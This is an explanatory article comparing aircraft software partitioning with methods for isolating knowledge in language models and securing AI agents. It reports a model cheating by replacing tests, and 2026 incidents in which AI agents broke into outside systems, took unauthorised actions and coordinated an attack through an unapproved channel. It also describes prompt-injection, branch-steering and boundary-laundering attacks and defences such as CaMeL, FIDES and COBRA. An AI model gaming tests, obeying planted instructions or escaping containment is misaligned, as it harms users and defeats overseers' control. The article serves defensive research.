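Cloud and colleagues tried to confine what a language model with 0.7 billion parameters learned about virology to a small set of neurons. They routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, because the rest of the network had come to depend on them. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text, followed by two virology documents. Its loss was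 still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so some of what it had learned about virology had stayed within the chosen neurons.

The confined knowledge can also be broader than the label. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single internal value, the words most aligned with that value also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this absorption. Once the chosen weights handle one example of a subject well, they also reduce errors on related examples, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Absorption is useful when developers cannot label every dangerous document, but it also leaves them without full control over what ends up in the chosen weights.

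### How much leaks out

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tightened the method. Cloud's team had blocked the error signals that pass backwards between layers, which still let some updates through. The new version blocks the updates to the weights directly, and it also trains the rest of the network to work without the removable weights:

| Type of example | Removable weights during the calculation | Weights that the example can change |
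|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | On | Only the removable weights |
| Labelled as something else | Off | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

In one experiment, a model with 64 million parameters learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, and the researchers then removed the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate the mistakes of a real classifier. To measure the leakage, they compared the result with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of Spanish. After training on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words), the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. The leakage was therefore

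965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent

It stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent even when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. It also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though all of these models are very small.

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing than an ordinary model to perform as well on other subjects. To test whether the biology was gone, they retrained the model on biology articles. It took 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model made to "unlearn" biology by a conventional adjustment after training took only 50.

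*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters and several removable modules. Its method, GRAM, can use a single training run to produce versions of a model with different knowledge. For five versions, GRAM took a fifth as much training as building a separate model for each version with the unwanted data left out.

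In an experiment with children's stories on many themes, each model was scored by the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. GRAM scored 0.94 on the common themes and 0.95 on special themes whose modules were switched on. With the deadlines module switched off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model trained without those stories still scored 0.65, because much of what it learned from other stories also applied to them. Switching off the module therefore worked about as well as leaving out the data, but neither made the model incapable of handling the theme.

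The separation in GRAM is also adjustable. In the story experiment, 30 per cent of the training batches on a special theme updated the core of the network as well as the module. Allowing more such updates makes the model better at the theme but leaves more knowledge of the theme in the core. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

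Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to their cheating model. They added two sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete after training. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged could change only the removable set, while training on other attempts could change both. The monitor did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by avoiding detection. With both sets in place, the model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of attempts. After they deleted the removable set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

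The method does not always work this well. Ward and colleagues report that models trained this way often do worse at the intended task than models trained with penalties, possibly because some useful knowledge ends up in the removable neurons. If the model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from. Undetected forms of cheating can also survive if they have little in common with the detected ones.

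All these methods provide a weaker guarantee than partitioning in an aircraft, where a memory table stops every stray write, whatever the faulty program does. The masks guarantee that a labelled example leaves certain weights unchanged, but unlabelled examples can still change them. Labels can also miss what an example teaches. In subliminal learning, for example, lists of numbers passed on a preference for wolves. The leakage of 0.7 per cent is an average over a set of texts, so it does not limit how much any particular answer may change.

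### What later training brings back

Developers who use a finished model often cannot retrain it from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, therefore tried to move dangerous knowledge within existing models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token. They added eight experts to each layer, then trained the new experts on hazardous texts and the original ones on general texts. Finally, they deleted the new experts and adjusted some of the remaining weights to suppress the dangerous knowledge that was left.

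They also tested whether the knowledge returned when developers trained the model further for ordinary use. They put the new experts back, trained the whole model on 250 million tokens of general instructions without life-science material, and deleted the experts again. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test about biological hazards, on which guessing would earn 25 per cent:

| Model | Original | After removal | After further training | Conventional unlearning, before and after the same training |
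|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1%, then 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4%, then 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2%, then 60.8% |

The new method kept much more of the knowledge out than conventional unlearning did. Even so, Intern-S2 regained almost half of what it had lost when it was trained further on data chosen to exclude the subject. Deleting the experts had lowered that model's score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and adjusting the remaining weights caused the rest of the original drop. Further training can reverse such an adjustment, which may explain the recovery.

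Removal also weakened other abilities. Qwen3.5's score on a general knowledge test fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. When the researchers removed knowledge of cyberattacks from Gemma 4, its score on mathematical word problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent, though further training recovered most of the loss. A safety case for such a model would have to cover mathematics as well as cyberattacks.

### Experts trained separately

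Developers can prevent interference between weights altogether by training the parts of a model separately. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), organisations each train an expert on their own private data. A router then combines these experts with one trained on public data, without joint training. On average, the combined model performed 41 per cent better, in relative terms, than the public expert alone, and 10.1 per cent better than models merged by earlier methods. An organisation can later withdraw its data by removing its expert, and the others need no retraining.

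This gives developers a real boundary, because training one expert cannot change another's weights. But the experts still meet in the output. Suppose an expert for dry runways estimates a heading of 4 degrees, and the developers add an expert for snow that estimates 8 degrees from the same image. If the router gives the snow expert a quarter of the influence, the result is

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 degrees

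The answer for a dry runway has changed by a degree, even though no weight in the dry-runway expert has changed. The new expert has affected the old function through the router, just as a partition can send wrong data through a permitted channel.

For an aircraft, a conventional switch would be easier to justify than a learned router. The switch would use only one network at a time and select the snow network only when, for example, the airport reports snow. The old network's results on clear runways would remain valid as long as the switch selected that network there. However, the aircraft would carry two networks that could not share what they learned, and engineers would have to show that the switch works and that changing networks during an approach is safe.

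### What to re-examine after retraining

How much of a safety case survives depends on which weights the developers changed and how the retrained part connects to the rest:

| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | What engineers must re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining shared weights | Partitioning, and proofs about guards and controllers that make no assumptions about the weights | Every function of the network, including those the developers did not mean to change |
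| Retraining one function's own weights, with the shared layers frozen | Test results for the other functions | The retrained function and everything that uses its output |
| Retraining with gradient routing | The same as for shared weights, unless the masks left a function's weights exactly as they were | Every function whose weights changed, and any knowledge the developers removed earlier |
| Adding an expert behind a learned router | Tests of each old expert on its own | The combined output in all conditions |
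| Adding a network behind a conventional switch | The old network's results wherever the switch still selects it | The new network, the switch and the change from one network to the other |
| Training on a monitor's verdicts | Tests of the monitor on faults that engineers inserted | Whether the monitor still detects the retrained network's errors |

If the safety case uses the network's failure rate, as the Littlewood-Rushby bound does, engineers have to measure that rate again after retraining, even when the evidence for the guard stays valid. If the guard or the planner uses a signal from inside the network, they must also check that retraining has not changed the signal's meaning.

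Two versions of a network can have the same average error rate but fail on different inputs. Suppose the old and new versions of a landing network each misplace the runway in 100 of 100,000 test images, but only 60 of those images are the same. The new version then fails on 40 images that the old one handled correctly. If a second network is supposed to catch these errors, and it fails on many of the same 40 images, the pair has become less safe although neither network has become less accurate. The engineers therefore have to compare the versions image by image and test the pair again.

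Much of this work can be automated. A computer can run a new network on every stored image overnight, which costs far less than repeating the flights. Stored images are less useful when the network steers the aircraft, because different steering would have produced different images, so those tests need a simulator or new flights. Developers also can't reuse the same images indefinitely, because retraining until the network passes gradually fits it to the test. The final measurement needs images that played no part in choosing the new version.

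## Does isolation hold for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as programs that read email, search the web or make payments. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and requests a tool, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation again before choosing the next step. A partition can contain an agent like any other program, but the agent's job is to read and act on text written by people other than its user, and one sentence in an email may be enough to redirect it.

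### How data becomes a command

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent is only supposed to read. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize recent emails, one of which tells it to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes the weakness to the fact that the model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of the sequence and treat the rest only as information.

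Aircraft software keeps data separate from instructions. If flight management sends the autopilot a wrong number, the autopilot may calculate a wrong command, but it still runs the same program. An instruction injected into a language-model agent's input in effect changes the program, because the agent works out its next step from everything it has read. When the agent fetches an email containing such an instruction, the email's author then controls what the agent does. In Kopetz's terms, an interface that should be elementary has become composite. The memory management unit does not block the email, because every character arrived through a permitted channel.

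Developers train models to ignore such instructions, with growing success. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 949 attacks on each of five models in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against the newer GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might still work, because participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

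Willison considers 99 per cent a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1 per cent. If each hostile email has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A trained model's resistance is therefore a statistic, like a landing network's accuracy, while the isolation premise has to hold whatever text arrives.

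### One email request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to enforce the boundary outside the model. It extends the design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work between two language models: a planner that can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

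In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The planner reads the request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, fetches the email and records that it comes from an untrusted source.
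3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program requires its answer to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address belongs to a known, trusted contact, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user for approval.

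Now suppose that an attacker wrote the email. The fixed plan and the tracking of values protect against different things:

| What the attacker wants | With the fixed plan alone | With tracking and the rule as well |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forwards the mailbox | Fails, because the program has no such step | Fails |
| The reminder goes to the attacker's address | Succeeds | The user sees the unknown address and can refuse |
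| The reminder goes to the wrong person among the user's contacts | Succeeds | Succeeds, because the rule trusts that address |

Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection that the fixed plan provides. The user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of actions the agent could take. Untrusted text may influence which of the planner's branches the agent follows, but it cannot add a branch. This is close to isolation in the avionics sense, because the protection holds however badly the quarantined model behaves, and nobody has to understand that model's weights.

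The protection assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a paper from a security company, points out that an attacker may persuade a user to enter a harmful prompt, which the planner would then read. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. Willison worries about leaving this to users, and about users approving everything because they are asked so often.

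### FIDES and the labelling of information

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, which is difficult if the right actions depend on what the data contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary is labeled untrusted if either document is.

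The main rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision does not depend on untrusted data. It may send information only to people allowed to read it.

The first rule would severely limit an ordinary agent, because everything it did after reading one untrusted email would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can still pass the text to a tool or have a quarantined model summarise it.

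Sometimes the planner needs information from the text. If a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the inbox, the quarantined model can output yes or no for whether there is one, and FIDES passes only that answer to the planner. An attacker might falsify the answer, but a single yes or no cannot carry an instruction. More answers give an attacker more influence: ten could select among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. Costa and colleagues did not test such restricted answers because most of their tasks did not need them.

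They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and attacks hidden in the data. The table gives results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The last four columns show the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
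| Ordinary agent with the rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted text let the agent complete some tasks that the rules would otherwise have blocked. The gain was larger with a better planner, and with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 per cent more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules, compared with 8 per cent more with GPT-4o.

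Some of the loss is unavoidable because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. CaMeL has the same difficulty, and Tallam and Miller put its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67 per cent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a wider family of designs that gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

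### Proving that the tracking works

FIDES's mathematical guarantee covers only direct flows of data. The agent cannot copy a secret into a message to someone not allowed to read it, but an observer may still infer something about the secret from the agent's choice of actions. Noninterference, which Di Vito considered for avionics, would rule out such inferences. Costa and colleagues think it would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then do almost nothing that outsiders might notice.

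Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that a form of noninterference is achievable. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved, in the proof checker Lean, that changing a secret input does not change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. A program can choose to trust a particular piece of untrusted data, but only through an explicit declaration that a reviewer can find.

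They also found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, a program might set a flag to "rich" and then clear it if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret. A later step can then send an email that depends on the flag and reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the part that tracks information, so whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. Repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

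Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL and compared it with an agent written in their own language, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with its rules switched off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with its rules switched on | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| LLMbda agent, with its checks on | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |

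Each agent tried every task only three times, so the difference between 32 and 36 means little. The LLMbda agent also did somewhat better when it could declare data trusted. Running on another model, Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 of 48 attempts with this option and 30 without it.

The high rates of resistance also need careful interpretation, because only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack really test the rules. In the other 97, a normal plan for the task has no step that the attacker could use, so the fixed plan usually defeats the attack without any tracking.

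### Agents that work through a screen

A planner can write a short program when its tools, such as "send email", have clear meanings. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has only clicks and keystrokes, and the same click might open a menu or confirm a bank transfer. The planner also has to plan for what the screen may show without seeing it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write many branches in advance, for example to deal with a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The design kept 57 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance with five attempts per task, and 28 per cent with one. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times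 as many because it called the planner again at every step.

A plan with more branches gives an attacker more options. A false button on a web page may cause the quarantined model to misread the screen, and the agent then follows a branch that suits the attacker. The planner wrote that branch, so control-flow integrity still holds. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to detect it by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by using a second model as a check, but their attacks defeated both methods.

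*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this weakness. Attacks succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time against the earlier design. The paper's new system, COBRA, also fixes in advance what each branch may do, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Conventional software checks every web request and tool call against these limits. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97 per cent of the earlier design's performance on the benchmark's harmless tasks. The benchmark counts an attack as successful when a harmful action violates the limits in force, so it tests the checks more thoroughly than the choice of limits.

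The limits block more attacks when they describe the permitted actions more precisely. In another test, the researchers first gave COBRA only a list of the websites the agent was allowed to contact. All 14 attacks that used an unauthorised operation on a permitted site succeeded. When the researchers also gave it a list of approved operations for each site, none succeeded. This resembles the difference between a memory table that protects whole devices and one that protects individual registers.

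Agents still complete fewer tasks when the planner cannot see the screen. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Sonnet 5 completed 51 per cent as an ordinary agent and 39 per cent when it filled both roles in COBRA. Zingrillo and colleagues suggest training planners to anticipate what screens will show.

### Combining agents that are each secure

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each agent with CaMeL and then connecting the agents fails, although this approach would follow from the argument for certifying parts separately. In their example, one agent coordinates two others, one that reads a database and one that sends messages. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

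The first two agents correctly treat the planted text as data. The coordinator then puts its summary into the request it writes for the messaging agent. That agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its planner follows the planted instruction and adds a step that sends the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

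In contract terms, the messaging agent assumed trustworthy instructions, but the coordinator did not guarantee them. The flaw is general. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, some request will make untrusted text part of an agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask an agent to use any of its tools and pass on the result.

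Multi-CaMeL divides every message between agents into two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planner cannot read. Labels stay attached to the data as it moves. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

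Most of the drop in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the divided channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The guarantee applies to agents arranged in a hierarchy, and the researchers have not extended it to agents that communicate freely or share a memory. Their software also has the interpreter's problem with steps that never run.

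### False content in permitted data

Two of 1,296 attempted attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent followed its plan, which treated the file as trusted because the user had told the agent to use it. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL failed on the same case, and they regard such cases as the limit of what information tracking can achieve.

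FIDES has a similar problem with manipulated summaries. An email might instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES would pass it on because its rules control where text goes, not whether it is accurate. FIDES could also require the summary to be trusted, but then the agent could not summarise mail from strangers. COBRA can't check the meaning of a comment that the agent is allowed to post. It also can't detect a dishonest server that misuses a legitimate request.

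Aircraft designers face the same limit when one function sends another a plausible wrong number. They check the number against an independent source or design the receiving function to tolerate an error. For a payment, the agent could compare the account number with earlier invoices, or the bank could delay transfers to new recipients. Such checks are easier to write for a number than for a paragraph of text.

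### What the platform has to withstand

A fault hypothesis is the set of assumptions engineers make about what may go wrong. Partitioning in aircraft must withstand anything the application software does, provided the platform is correct and the integrator has configured it correctly. CaMeL's hypothesis has the same form, with the interpreter and its rules in place of the kernel and its tables. It covers any answer the quarantined model might give, but not a mistake in the interpreter.

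Agents make the condition on the platform much harder to rely on. A maintenance log with a faulty address calculation would hit a gap in the memory table only by accident. An agent that meets an obstacle may try one route after another, so it is far more likely to find any gap, and engineers can no longer expect a small configuration error to remain harmless. A partition without gaps still holds, because "anything the software does" includes searching for them.

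Isolation failed in several incidents in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to work in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into outside systems. In its first review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three such incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but a prompt cannot enforce isolation.

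The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. No barrier failed, because the permitted access was enough to cause the harm.

Isolation between agents failed as well. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry into about 1,200 OpenAI agents that ran in separate sandboxes, restricted environments meant to contain them. Over a week in July 2026, the agents communicated through an unapproved channel. According to the full report, published under the same title by the independent evaluator METR (2026), agents used the channel to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for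 sharing AI models.

In the misconfigured tests and the July incident, the agents used connections that the designers had not intended, so this evidence does not show that partitioning is impossible for agents. It does show that their designers have much more to control than an aircraft's integrator does. The integrator can list every permitted channel in the configuration tables, but an agent with internet access can leave a message on any site that another agent reads. The autopilot and autothrottle once disturbed each other in a similar way, through the aircraft they both controlled.

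OpenAI responded mainly by strengthening the platform. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions, and had paused its largest planned training run of one type. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

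By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access. The company's strongest models now test the containment continually. This suits a threat that searches for gaps, but the testing models may miss the same gaps as the models they are meant to contain. OpenAI also requires safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

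A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone has to recognise the problem before giving the order. An agent that takes one action per second could take 35 more actions after the order. The timer on an aircraft computer acts within milliseconds and does not depend on anyone noticing a fault. The halt can limit the damage from a failure of isolation, but preventing that failure still depends on closing the channels beforehand.
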